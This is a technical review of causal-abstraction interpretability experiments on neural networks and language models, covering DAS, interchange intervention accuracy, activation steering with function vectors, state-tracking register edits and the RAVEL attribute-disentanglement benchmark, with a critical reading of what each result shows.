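Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to feed-forward networks with 16 or 32 neurons per layer, trained to perfect accuracy on the equality task. They compared the two-relation algorithm with one that computes only the left relation as an intermediate step, and with one that passes along the identity of the first object. All three algorithms solve the task perfectly. Guessing would give an IIA of about 50%.

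| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA, layer 1 | Best IIA, layer 2 | Best IIA, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| Left relation only | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 55% | 52% |

The two relations are there in the first layer. The low scores further on may mean that the network has by then merged them into the answer. One dimension per relation was enough for 88% in the 16-neuron network, two gave 97%, and eight gave 100%. The neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached only 73%. (A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%, but the article prints the same nine brute-force scores for its next experiment, presumably by mistake.)

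These scores are the best of three runs. According to the captions, they were measured on training data, although Geiger and colleagues also generated 19,200 test pairs. Using training data matters little here, because the rotation matrix for 16 coordinates has only 256 entries and was trained on 640,000 pairs.

When DAS searched for the left relation alone in the 16-neuron network, it scored at most 90%. Yet the rotation that scored 100% on both relations must also swap the left one correctly by itself, since some of its test cases swapped only that relation. If both searches used the same network, a nearly perfect solution existed and gradient descent did not find it.

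Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, which answer the equality task at chance. DAS couldn't raise IIA in small networks, but it did in networks with hidden layers far larger than the input, because they gave it more random structure to search through. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) revisits the same task with non-linear alignment maps.

To check whether the subspace for the left relation stored the objects themselves, they trained a second rotation inside it, looking for a part that held the first object's identity. Its IIA was 50% to 51%, no better than chance. They conclude that the network encodes equality separately from the objects. The evidence is again a failed search, limited to linear parts half the size of the original subspace, but it agrees with the failure to find the first object's identity anywhere in the layer.

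### A variable that came apart

The same check gave the opposite result on a language task. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction, so "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't entail that they are not playing instruments. The natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, and it reverses the word relation if they do.

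BERT solved the task perfectly, and DAS aligned both variables with 100% IIA at layer 9 of 12, using 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable. IIA was 67% at layer 7 and 86% at layer 11. Training scores are weaker evidence here because the rotation has about 590,000 entries and at most 24,000 pairs to learn from.

Then they searched inside the entailment subspace for the identity of one of the words, and this time IIA was 97% to 98%. The apparent representation of "taxi entails car" was almost entirely a representation of the two separate words, "taxi" and "car". Swapping it also swaps the relation, because the words affect the answer only through their relation.

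The entailment algorithm correctly predicts what BERT does after each swap, but this perfect score doesn't show that BERT has worked out the entailment by layer 9. BERT may only have gathered the words by then, leaving later layers to compare them. Calling the layer 9 representation "entailment" implies that the comparison is finished. To justify that name, the experimenter has to test whether an algorithm that stores only the uncompared words there would predict the results equally well.

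### Boundless DAS on Alpaca

The equality networks had a few dozen neurons per layer. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Each of Alpaca's states has 4,096 dimensions, which made trying every subspace size impractical, so the paper's method, Boundless DAS, learns the size along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate has a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to insert. Training gradually pushes each weight to 0 or 1, so that the coordinate is either left alone or swapped.

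Alpaca had to say yes if a price lay between two bounds and no otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms that would all solve this task.

| Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 90% | about 50% |
| Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 86% | about 50% |
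| Midpoint of the two bounds | 70% | about 60% |
| The pair of bounds itself | 72% | about 60% |

The boundary checks clearly score highest. The model's own mistakes largely limit how high IIA can go, so 86% and 90% are about as good as one could expect.

This task is also better than the equality task at separating a relation from the values it is computed from. Suppose the bounds are $5.49 and $8.49, the base price is $4.00 and the source price is $9.00. Both prices are outside the range, so both answers are no. Swapping in only the source's value for "above the lower bound" makes both conditions true, and the algorithm's answer becomes yes. Swapping in the source price leaves the answer at no, because $9.00 is above the upper bound. The two hypotheses predict different answers because the price affects both boundary checks.

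Wu and colleagues then kept a learned alignment fixed and changed the task. An alignment trained on the bounds $5.49 and $8.49 had an IIA of 94% on those bounds and 95% on $2.51 and $5.51. IIA was 83% when irrelevant text preceded the instruction, and also 83% when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

These transfer tests were necessary. On an untrained LLaMA, which could not do the task at all, Boundless DAS still reached up to 69% IIA, slightly more than the 66% from always giving the most common answer. It could even find a subspace that made the untrained network more likely to output "dog" and "give". The untrained network's score fell to zero on every transfer test.

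### Carrying the one

The test is informative only if it can fail, and addition shows that it can. The school algorithm has an obvious intermediate variable, the carry. In 17 + 25, the ones column gives 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes this test for two-digit sums. DAS's best score was 35% in Google's Gemma-2, which is chance level, and 65% in Meta's Llama-3.1. Its best scores in the same models were 88% and 84% for a variable that holds the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

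Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, ran a stricter version of the test on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model that writes out its working. The two four-digit sums in each pair differed in the carry into one column, and the swap should change only that column's digit. For example, 4,137 + 2,245 = 6,382 has a carry into the tens column and 5,221 + 1,351 does not, so the swap should change the first answer to 6,372. Every swap should change the answer, and the whole answer had to be right, so a swap that did nothing or a model that guessed would score close to zero.

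Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs, trying four layers and two positions in the working, and used another 256 pairs to choose the best version. On 64 held-out pairs, it produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases (1 pair) for an early checkpoint of the model and 12.5% (8 pairs) for the final one. Even with the generous 17-point margin for sampling error, the final model's rate would be under 30%, which is too low to support the hypothesis. The chosen subspace took up about half of the state, yet swapping it rarely changed the target digit. In the early checkpoint, the swap changed some other digit in more than a third of cases.

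Two simpler edits did no better. Probes at the end of the prompt identified whether there was a carry with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always giving the more common answer. But pushing the state along the probe's direction moved the model no closer to the predicted answer than pushing it in random directions did. Patching the whole state at layer 27, on the eight tokens before the column's calculation, never produced the predicted answer.

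### What a failed search rules out

Olmo must deal with carries somehow, because it got at least 97% of sums right when a carry ran through every column. Dalton's result counts only against the claim that swapping a rotated subspace at one of the tested sites exchanges the carry. Wu and colleagues had warned that a failed search doesn't prove that a variable is missing, since the search isn't exhaustive and can only test algorithms that somebody has thought of.

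One possible cause is the search itself. A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has 16.8 million entries, and 1,024 pairs is little data to fit it with. DAS apparently missed a good alignment even in a network with 16 neurons per layer and 640,000 pairs to fit the rotation.

The intervention site is another possible explanation. DAS swapped the state at one token and one layer, but the model may spread the carry over several. The digits of the base problem also remain in the context, so later layers may attend to them and recompute the carry. Two-thirds of the way through the written working, probes for the incoming carry were only 57% and 61% accurate, against a baseline of 57%.

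Both *MIB* and Dalton raise a non-linear code as a possible explanation for the failure. *MIB* says that the variable may not exist in these models, or may be in a form that no rotation can isolate. Dalton's whole-state patches help test this explanation, because copying a complete state copies whatever it encodes, linearly or not. If the eight patched states had held the only copy of the carry, the patch should at least have pushed the target digit towards the predicted one, but on average it did not. A non-linear code in those states is therefore not enough to explain the failure, although one elsewhere might be. The model may also add by some method that has no separate carry.

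Some evidence supports allowing a more flexible map. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on MIB, methods with non-linear components located variables substantially better. But more flexible maps can also pass the test for the wrong reason more easily, and even linear maps can do so.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) gives an example from grammar. Suppose one coordinate of a state sets the verb, with −1 for "is" and +1 for "are". Another records the subject's gender, with −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and nothing later in the network uses it. An interchange is then made along the direction halfway between the two coordinates, with a sentence about a man as the base and one about a woman as the source. The two states have the same verb coordinate but differ by 4 in gender. Projecting that difference onto the halfway direction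 adds 2 to each coordinate of the base, so the verb coordinate goes from −1 to +1 and "is" becomes "are". Gender now seems to control the verb, though it has no influence on the verb in the unedited network.

Sutter and colleagues found such spurious variables in pretrained models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. If a more flexible map did align a carry with Olmo's activations, high IIA alone would not show that the model computes with one. The alignment would also have to hold under the kind of changes that reduced the untrained LLaMA's score to zero.

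## Editing a tracked state compared with adding a task vector

The searches for a carry may have failed because nobody knew where in the model to look. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, avoided that problem by training a model to write out its intermediate state after every step, so they knew where the state should be and what the model should do with it next. They also studied function vectors, which are steering vectors that make a model perform a task such as translation. They tested whether adding one puts the model into the state it reaches when it performs the task unaided.

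### A walk with a hidden bit

The model reads a starting state and a list of up to six moves, and must give the final state. Each of the eight possible states has a visible coordinate of two bits (00, 01, 10 or 11) and one hidden bit. Shih and colleagues used two sets of rules for the moves, which mathematicians call Q₈ and D₈.

With a suitable numbering of the states, the D₈ rules are short. Move A flips the first visible bit and move B flips the second. Either move also flips the hidden bit if the first visible bit was 1 beforehand. Starting from 00 with hidden bit 0, the order of the moves matters:

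| Moves | State after one move | State after two moves |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10, hidden 0 | 11, hidden 1 |
| B, then A | 01, hidden 0 | 11, hidden 0 |

Both walks end at 11, because the visible coordinate depends only on how often each move occurs. The hidden bit differs, so counting moves is not enough to find it. (The bit is hidden only in this sense, since the model prints both parts of the state.)

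In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained small transformers on the same two sets of rules to give the state after each of 100 moves, with no written states to read back. From the 17th move onwards, the models got the visible coordinate right over 99.9% of the time, but the hidden bit only about 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to write the state after every move before giving its final answer. At each step, the model then only has to combine the last state it wrote with the next move.

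### Rewriting the bit

They edited the activation at the token that prints the current hidden bit, at layer 12 of 28. Let s be the current state, and s̃ the state with the same visible coordinate and the opposite hidden bit. From separate examples they computed μ(s), the average activation in each state, and then replaced the activation h by

h + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here Π projects onto a 16-dimensional subspace built from the differences between the averages for hidden bit 1 and hidden bit 0. Four visible values give only four such differences, so it is unclear where the 16 dimensions come from. The size hardly matters, because one direction was enough for the full effect in Q₈ and two in D₈. The printed text is unchanged and still shows the original bit.

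Suppose the record shows 11 with hidden bit 1, and the edit sets the internal value to 0. Write A′ for the reverse of A, which flips the first visible bit and flips the hidden bit only if the first visible bit was 0. The rules then give these predictions:

| Next move | Next hidden bit, original state | Next hidden bit, edited state |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| A′ | 1 | 0 |

An edit that only pushed the model towards printing 1 would give the predicted answer for A but the wrong one for A′. To get both right, the model has to apply the move to the edited value.

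The model gave the predicted next bit in 80% of cases in Q₈ and 91% in D₈. Edits of the same rank in random directions, or in directions perpendicular to the chosen subspace, gave it in about 2%. Replacing the whole activation with the average for s̃ worked no better than the small edit. (The 2% is surprisingly low. An edit that did nothing would still agree with the prediction whenever the model made an ordinary mistake, and Shih and colleagues elsewhere put its unedited accuracy on this step at roughly 80% to 90%.)

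### Two controls

In the first control, the move swap, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and compared pairs of next moves that should lead to opposite hidden bits, like A and A′ above. The model's answer matched the bit for the move it was given more often than the bit for the other move, by 57 percentage points in Q₈ and 68 in D₈. With only two possible answers, this means it was right about 79% of the time in Q₈ and 84% in D₈. If the edit had only pushed the model towards one fixed answer, there would have been no gap.

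The second control tests whether an edit transfers the next answer. All the moves are in the prompt from the start, so the activation at a state token might already contain that answer as well as the current state. Shih and colleagues therefore took the edited value from a single real run whose own next hidden bit conflicted with the prediction. The model followed the move in its own prompt in 80% of cases in Q₈ and 90% in D₈.

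In the remaining cases, the edit may have failed, as it did about equally often in the main test, so they are not evidence that the model copied the source's answer. Under these rules, flipping the current hidden bit always flips the next one. The source's next bit can therefore differ from the prediction only if it equals the bit the model should have given without any edit.

The second control is an interchange intervention, whereas the main edit adds a difference of means at strength 1. The projection should remove little of that difference, because the subspace was built from such differences. The main edit is almost the same as adding the politeness vector, except that the experimenter chooses the vector according to the current state. The averaged value and the value from a single run worked equally well. The test is therefore strict because its prediction changes with the next move,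 not because of the arithmetic of the edit.

Experiments with the board game Othello also tested additive edits against strict predictions. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes a model trained on sequences of moves. Adding a direction to its residual stream could change its internal record of a square, for example from the player's own piece to the opponent's. The model then predicted moves that would be newly legal on the altered board. Zhang and Li used interchange to test a longer chain of consequences. In a recurrent network trained on a puzzle with 60 states, they swapped a few directions of the internal state between two runs, then fed both runs the same further moves. The class of states the network was tracking transferred with the swapped part and updated correctly as the moves continued.

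### What the model is reading

Shih and colleagues call the edited part of the activation a register, by analogy with the small stores that a processor computes from. Their evidence supports this, but the register holds a bit that the model has just written as a token. A probe can therefore read the hidden bit perfectly from that token in any model, whether or not it was trained on the task. The results show that the model computes its next state from its internal record of the written one. They do not show that a model would keep such a register if it had nowhere to write.

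The edit worked only after training on the written states. Agreement stayed at chance in the original Qwen model and in a version trained on the same moves with only the final answers. Those two models probably could not do the step at all in Q₈, since probes for the next hidden bit reached only 54% and 52%. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about whether they store the current state in some other form.

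The result replicated in Mistral-7B, a model from another family. After training on written states, the model had 93% agreement in Q₈ and 94% in D₈, and its gaps on the two controls were 84 to 89 points. The versions without that training had 44% to 54% agreement.

In these tests the experimenters supplied the correct states up to the edit. They also let the Qwen model write its own states, and kept only the runs that were correct up to the edited token (46% in Q₈ and 77% in D₈). Agreement in those runs was 90% in D₈ but 66% in Q₈, below the 70% pass mark that Shih and colleagues had set in advance. The final answer matched the edited state in 72% of runs in Q₈ and 85% in D₈. These matches are weaker evidence than they may seem, because once the model has written one altered state, it can continue from that text.

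They also examined how the register affects the next answer. In Q₈, blocking one attention link at layer 22 removed 94% of the model's preference for the edited state. In D₈, the same link accounted for only 24%, and a set of four links for about 69%. A value that occupies one or two directions can therefore reach the output through several parts of the network.

### Function vectors

A language model can often pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After "dog → perro, cat → gato, house →", it will probably continue with "casa". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, isolated a vector that can replace the examples:

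1. They ran the model on many correct prompts for a task and averaged each attention head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then inserted one head's average at a time and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.
3. They chose the heads with the largest average rise across tasks (ten of them in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters) and summed their average outputs. This sum is the function vector.
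4. They added it to the last token's activation, about a third of the way through the layers, in prompts with no examples.

Across six tasks, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the complete activation raised it only to 9.5%. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that each model answered correctly when given ten examples.

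Shih and colleagues' correspondence hypothesis is that adding the task vector puts the model into the state that the examples would have produced. They derive two predictions from it. Copying the natural activation from a correct prompt should work at the site where steering works, and steering should still work when the vector does not exceed the length of the natural change at that site.

### Five edits to the same prompts

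They tested these predictions on present-to-past conversion in Qwen2.5-7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B. For each model they used separate data to choose a task, a layer and a strength at which steering worked well. The edits came after block (layer) 7 of 28 in Qwen and block 8 of 32 in Llama. The test used 64 new prompts per model, each in a correct version with ten examples and a version with the same answers shuffled. Every edit changed only the last token's activation in the run on the shuffled prompt:

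1. *Repeated copy.* Replace the activation with the one from the correct prompt, after the chosen block and after every later block.
2. *Single copy.* Make this replacement after the chosen block only. This is whole-state patching.
3. *Ordinary steering.* Add the function vector, multiplied by 15 in Qwen and by 10 in Llama.
4. *Natural-size steering.* Add the function vector, rescaled to the length of the difference between the two prompts' activations.
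5. *Other directions.* Add a different vector, rescaled to the length used in ordinary steering.

They scored each edit by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to another answer from the same task, then divided the average gain by the average gain from the repeated copy. The repeated copy also replaces the state after the last block, from which the model directly computes its next-token scores, so it comes close to reproducing the correct prompt's output. A score of 1 therefore means roughly that an edit closed the gap between the shuffled prompt and the correct one.

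| Edit to the last token | Qwen, present to past | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated copy (reference) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Single copy | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Ordinary steering | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural-size steering | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| The prompt's own natural change, lengthened | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change on other prompts, lengthened | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
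| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Both predictions failed. The natural activation had almost no effect at the chosen block, while the function vector closed 54% of the gap there in Qwen and 82% in Llama. In absolute terms, the steering effects in the two models were similar, each raising the odds of the right answer over the alternative roughly tenfold. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

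Without the multipliers, the vectors would be only about 5 and 2.6 times as long as the natural change. Large multipliers are common in this kind of work. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried multipliers up to 24 in the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, and up to 30 in two of Google's Gemma models.

The failure of natural-size steering adds less evidence than it appears to. If the effect were proportional to the vector's length, a vector 77 times shorter would score 0.544 / 77, or 0.007, which is what Shih and colleagues measured in Qwen. In Llama, proportionality would give 0.032, which is within the margin of error of the measured 0.017. These results show no sign of a threshold length at which the vector switches a task on.

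### Size and direction

In Llama, only the task's own function vector clearly helped. Other vectors of the same length had no measurable effect, except the random one, which made the right answer less likely. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the effect.

In Qwen, the natural change worked as well as the function vector once Shih and colleagues scaled it to the same length, so the effective edit and the natural change differ mainly in size. But another task's function vector worked just as well, so successful steering here is poor evidence that the vector represents the past tense. The scoring may partly explain this result, because the alternative answer is another output of the same task. For "swim", the comparison might be between "swam" and "made". Anything that made the model respond more strongly to the word "swim" could raise this score without making the model form past tenses.

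Shih and colleagues warn against treating this as a general difference between Qwen and Llama, because the task, layer and strength also differed.

They call the effective edits unnatural only in the sense that the edits are much larger than the matched natural change. A stricter definition, under which an edit is unnatural if it moves activations to values that no input produces, would cover nearly every steering edit. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a random steering vector almost surely does this. Some of these departures are harmless, so the size of an edit is more informative than whether any input could produce the resulting activations.

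### What happens after the vector goes in

Adding a large vector at an early block might still produce a natural task state a few layers later. To check, Shih and colleagues added a function vector at its usual block and subtracted the same vector at a later block, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed from it. They tested 14 vectors across the two models. Subtracting the vector early always removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only if they waited until blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen, or 18 to 25 in Llama. They found no evidence that the model quickly turns the vector into a task state that persists after the vector is subtracted.

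Another explanation is that the added vector may stay in the residual stream until it reaches the layers that normally read the output of the heads it came from. Subtracting it before those layers would then remove it before it could act. Those heads are at layers 16 to 18 in Qwen, and the Llama vector comes from a single head at layer 13, so in both models the experimenters added the vector well before the layers that normally produce it. If this explanation is right, steering adds a real signal, but earlier than usual and at 10 or 15 times its usual strength. The explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, where unrelated vectors also worked, and none of the experiments tests it directly.

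Shih and colleagues ruled out one simple account, that the vector makes the model give whatever answer is correct. They had the models answer with arbitrary labels and then swapped which label was correct. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels 93% of the time and Llama 70%. Swapping the labels did not reverse the effect of steering, though it would have under that account, and part of the effect remained tied to the same literal label.

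### A function vector for the hidden bit

One experiment combines the two halves of the study by applying function-vector steering to the state-tracking model. Vectors made from example prompts transferred poorly, so Shih and colleagues computed head averages from the written Q₈ states. They took the difference between the averages for the two hidden bits, summed it over five heads and added eight times the result at the same token and layer as the register edit.

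Adding the function vector produced the target next bit on 64.3% of held-out examples, compared with 80% for the register edit. The function vector was 2.19 times as long as the register edit, and the cosine between them was only 0.254. Between 6% and 13% of the function vector's squared length was inside the 16-dimensional register subspace. Shih and colleagues conclude that successful steering did not write directly to the register, though later layers might still turn it into a register write.

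The percentages understate the overlap. A random vector would have only about 0.4% of its energy in 16 of the model's 3,584 dimensions. A vector 2.19 times as long as the register edit, with a cosine of 0.254 to it, moves the activation about 0.56 times as far in the edit's direction as the edit itself does, which is slightly more than halfway from the average for one hidden bit to the average for the other.

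So the function vector may succeed because of the small part of it that writes to the register, while the rest has little effect. Steering with only the rest would show whether this is true, but Shih and colleagues don't report such a test. Their experiment therefore adds another case of non-identifiability but doesn't show that the two edits work through different mechanisms.

### Could copying one state have missed the task?

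The failure of the single copy depends heavily on where Shih and colleagues made it. They chose the block where steering worked, but the last token may not yet hold the task there. According to earlier work that Wang and colleagues describe, lower layers process the examples and middle layers then gather them into a representation of the task at the last token. The heads Shih and colleagues selected are at layers 13 to 18, so the natural activation at block 7 or 8 may have had little information about the task to transfer.

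Copies at better-chosen layers do work. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) copied the last token's activation from a prompt with examples into a run with a new question and no examples, using a middle layer selected for this purpose. Across 18 tasks and several models, this single copy kept around 80% to 90% of the accuracy achieved with examples. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, accuracy on present-to-past conversion was 100% with the copy and 98% with examples, and accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation was 78% with the copy and 82% with examples.

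Copying in a state can also work when the prompt contains conflicting examples. In another test, Hendel and colleagues left examples of present-to-past conversion in the prompt and copied in a state from a prompt about "-ing" forms. The model then gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, tested the same Llama model on almost the same task. They averaged the last token's natural activations over prompts that combined two steps, finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish. They then copied this average into prompts that called for only one of the steps and gave no examples. At the best layer for each step, the copy recovered 91% of the benefit of examples for opposites and 45% for translation. Llama-3.1-8B can therefore take up a translation task, at least in part, from one natural state copied at a suitable layer.

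*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) likewise found that copying a single state into Llama 3.1 8B redirected its output most strongly when the state was copied into the middle-to-late layers. Shih and colleagues had copied theirs a quarter of the way through the model's layers.

A model may also spread a task over several tokens, so that copying the state of one token is not enough at any layer. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, copied last-token states for 14 simple tasks in Google's Gemma 3 models. For two tasks that involved counting, the copies recovered less than half of the accuracy that the models reached with 32 examples, although the models had clearly learned from those examples. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks require more state tracking than one local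 representation provides.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports that the effect of swapping states between a base model and its fine-tuned version also depends on layer and position. From layer 12 on, swapping the states at the positions after a text transferred the difference between the models. In lower layers the difference was spread out, and swapping the states at all positions had the clearest effect.

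Later layers can undo a copy or an edit even when the model uses the state. In the Othello model of *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers flipped a piece's colour in the internal record at one layer, and the next layer restored the original colour. The change lasted only when they repeated the edit at later layers. Copying the state at a single layer would therefore have missed the model's use of this board state. The repeated copy that Shih and colleagues used as their reference cannot settle the question for function vectors, because it also replaces the final state that determines the output.

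Shih and colleagues accept most of these limits. Their single copy changed one token and left the shuffled examples' activations unchanged. They say the task state may lie at another position or layer, or be spread over several. Their result rules out only the claim that steering at that site works by restoring the natural activation there. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) supports this narrower conclusion. Yang, Cho and colleagues used gradient descent to train vectors that make Llama-3.1-8B perform a task, without requiring them to resemble any natural state. At every layer, these vectors worked better than ones extracted from natural activations, and they still had some effect in late layers where the extracted ones largely failed.

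## Facts about cities: changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

The experiments on hidden bits and function vectors mostly scored each edit on one answer. Such a score doesn't show whether the edit also changed other answers. When a language model reads the word "Paris", its state at that word helps it answer questions about the city's country, language, continent and time zone. Anyone who claims to have found the part of that state that holds the country should be able to change the model's answer about the country without changing the others.

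*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this requirement into a benchmark for comparing methods. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. The six attributes for cities are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

### Moving Paris to Japan

The base input is a prompt about Paris, such as "People in Paris speak". The source input may be another prompt of this kind or just a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city". The experimenter takes a subspace that supposedly holds the country and copies that part of the state from the last token of "Tokyo" to the last token of "Paris". In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe the intended result as a model that places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

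| Question about Paris | No edit | Only the country copied | Everything copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Japan | Japan |
| Language | French | French | Japanese |
| Continent | Europe | Europe | Asia |

Huang and colleagues score an edit to attribute A as follows:

Cause(A) = share of swaps after which a question about A gets the source city's value

Isolate(A) = share of swaps after which a question about another attribute still gets the base city's value, averaged over the other attributes

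Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Isolate(A)]

Cause is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on questions where the answer should change, and Isolate is the IIA on questions where it shouldn't. An edit that does nothing has an Isolate score near 100% and a Cause score near zero, so its average is about 50%. An edit that transfers everything also averages about 50%, with the two scores reversed. A method's average therefore has to be clearly above 50% to be evidence that the method separates the attributes.

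Huang and colleagues require interchanges because most values an experimenter could write into a state never occur on any input. Copying from Tokyo inserts a value the model computes for a real city. The edited state as a whole is almost certainly still unnatural, because no real city is French-speaking and in both Japan and Europe.

### The 2024 comparison

The original study used Llama2-7B, on entities and prompts for which the model usually gave the right answer. It tested each method on entities that were absent from training, and separately on new prompt wordings. These are the Disentangle scores, averaged over the five types of entity:

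| Part of the state that the method swaps | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Subspace found by a linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Plain dimensions chosen by a trained mask | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| The same, with multi-task training | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Subspace found by DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
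| The same, with multi-task training (MDAS) | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The first four methods did no better than an edit that does nothing. The whole-state copy did worse, damaging other attributes more often than it transferred the intended one. The remaining methods all learned from the results of swaps. Ordinary DAS training rewards only the Cause score, while multi-task training also penalises any change to the other attributes.

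Huang and colleagues did not test difference of means. The closest method they tested was a probe-based search for a subspace whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute. The results again show a gap between what researchers can read from a state and what the model uses. A linear probe at layer 7 predicted the continent of an unfamiliar city with 96% accuracy, but swapping the probe-based subspace at layer 16 changed the model's answer to the source city's continent only 21% of the time.

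The averages hide large differences in how methods fail. For new cities, the separate scores were:

| Method | Country: Cause / Isolate | Language: Cause / Isolate | Continent: Cause / Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 70% / 40% | 5% / 92% | 15% / 83% |
| Linear probe | 56% / 38% | 48% / 45% | 21% / 89% |
| DAS | 84% / 30% | 74% / 36% | 86% / 67% |
| MDAS | 66% / 83% | 52% / 86% | 69% / 92% |

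Swapping the subspace that DAS found left the other answers intact only 30% of the time, so the subspace holds much more than the country. This doesn't show in the Cause score, which on its own would suggest that DAS had found the country. MDAS scored 18 points lower than DAS on Cause but 53 points higher on Isolate.

Multi-task training can also produce an edit that mostly does nothing. On new verbs, MDAS produced the intended past tense in only 1.2% of cases, with an Isolate score of 88%. The test may be unreasonable here, because the past tense and the third-person singular share a stem. To pass, an edit would have to give "walk" the third-person singular "walks" and the past tense "jumped".

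### Should the language stay French?

A similar doubt applies to cities. Country and language proved hard to separate, as did latitude and longitude, and the same pairs gave trouble to all five methods that Huang and colleagues trained with supervision. One explanation is that every search failed in the same way. Another is that the model works out one attribute from the other. Compare two high-level models:

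- *Separate look-ups.* The city determines the country, and the city also determines the language.
- *A chain.* The city determines the country, and the country determines the language.

If the model infers a city's language from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese. RAVEL would count that as a failure of isolation, even though the edit changed only one variable. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable in the model, and regard evidence of this as a finding about how it organises knowledge.

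The MDAS results are some evidence against a chain in which the model derives one attribute from another, at least for some attributes. MDAS's country swaps left other attributes unchanged 83% of the time on cities not used in training, even though a city's country determines its continent. This evidence is limited because MDAS searched for a subspace with this property, and its swaps changed the country itself in only two-thirds of cases.

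The layer at which the swap is made may also matter. For MDAS's country subspace, the Isolate score rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16. That would fit a model that first identifies the city and later represents its attributes separately, so that an early swap changes something several attributes depend on.

### MIB and later results

*MIB*, the 2025 benchmark that supplied the two-digit carry test, includes RAVEL's questions about country, continent and language. MIB's high-level model for these questions assumes a separate look-up for each attribute. Another variable records which attribute the prompt asks for, and the output is that attribute's value. Half the test questions ask about the swapped attribute and half about a different one, so a single IIA score combines Cause and Isolate.

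Because of this balance, copying the full vector from "Tokyo" to "Paris" can at best get right the half of the answers that should change, and it makes the other half wrong. The problem is worse at the last token of the prompt, where the state in later layers already contains the source's answer. If the source asks for Tokyo's continent and the base asks for a country, the copy may make the model say "Asia".

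The table gives each method's IIA at its best layer. The scores for random subspaces come from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), which used them as a baseline for its method.

| Part swapped | Gemma-2 2B: continent, country, language | Llama-3.1 8B: continent, country, language |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62%, 51%, 55% | 62%, 51%, 57% |
| Whole state | 62%, 57%, 56% | 62%, 53%, 57% |
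| Masked sparse autoencoder features | 72%, 56%, 59% | 72%, 57%, 57% |
| Masked plain dimensions | 71%, 65%, 58% | 80%, 59%, 64% |
| DAS | 85%, 67%, 70% | 83%, 64%, 70% |

A random subspace scores above 50%, presumably because some base and source cities share the attribute, and they share a continent most often. DAS scores more than 20 points above that baseline for continents but only 13 to 16 points above it for countries. The 67% score for country is therefore much weaker support than it would be if an edit that did nothing scored zero.

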